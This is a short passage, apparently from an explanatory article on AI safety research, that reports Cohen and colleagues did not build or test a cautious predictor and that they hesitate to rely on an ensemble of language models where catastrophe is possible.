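Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such a predictor and didn't test one. An ensemble of language models could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble includes every important possibility.
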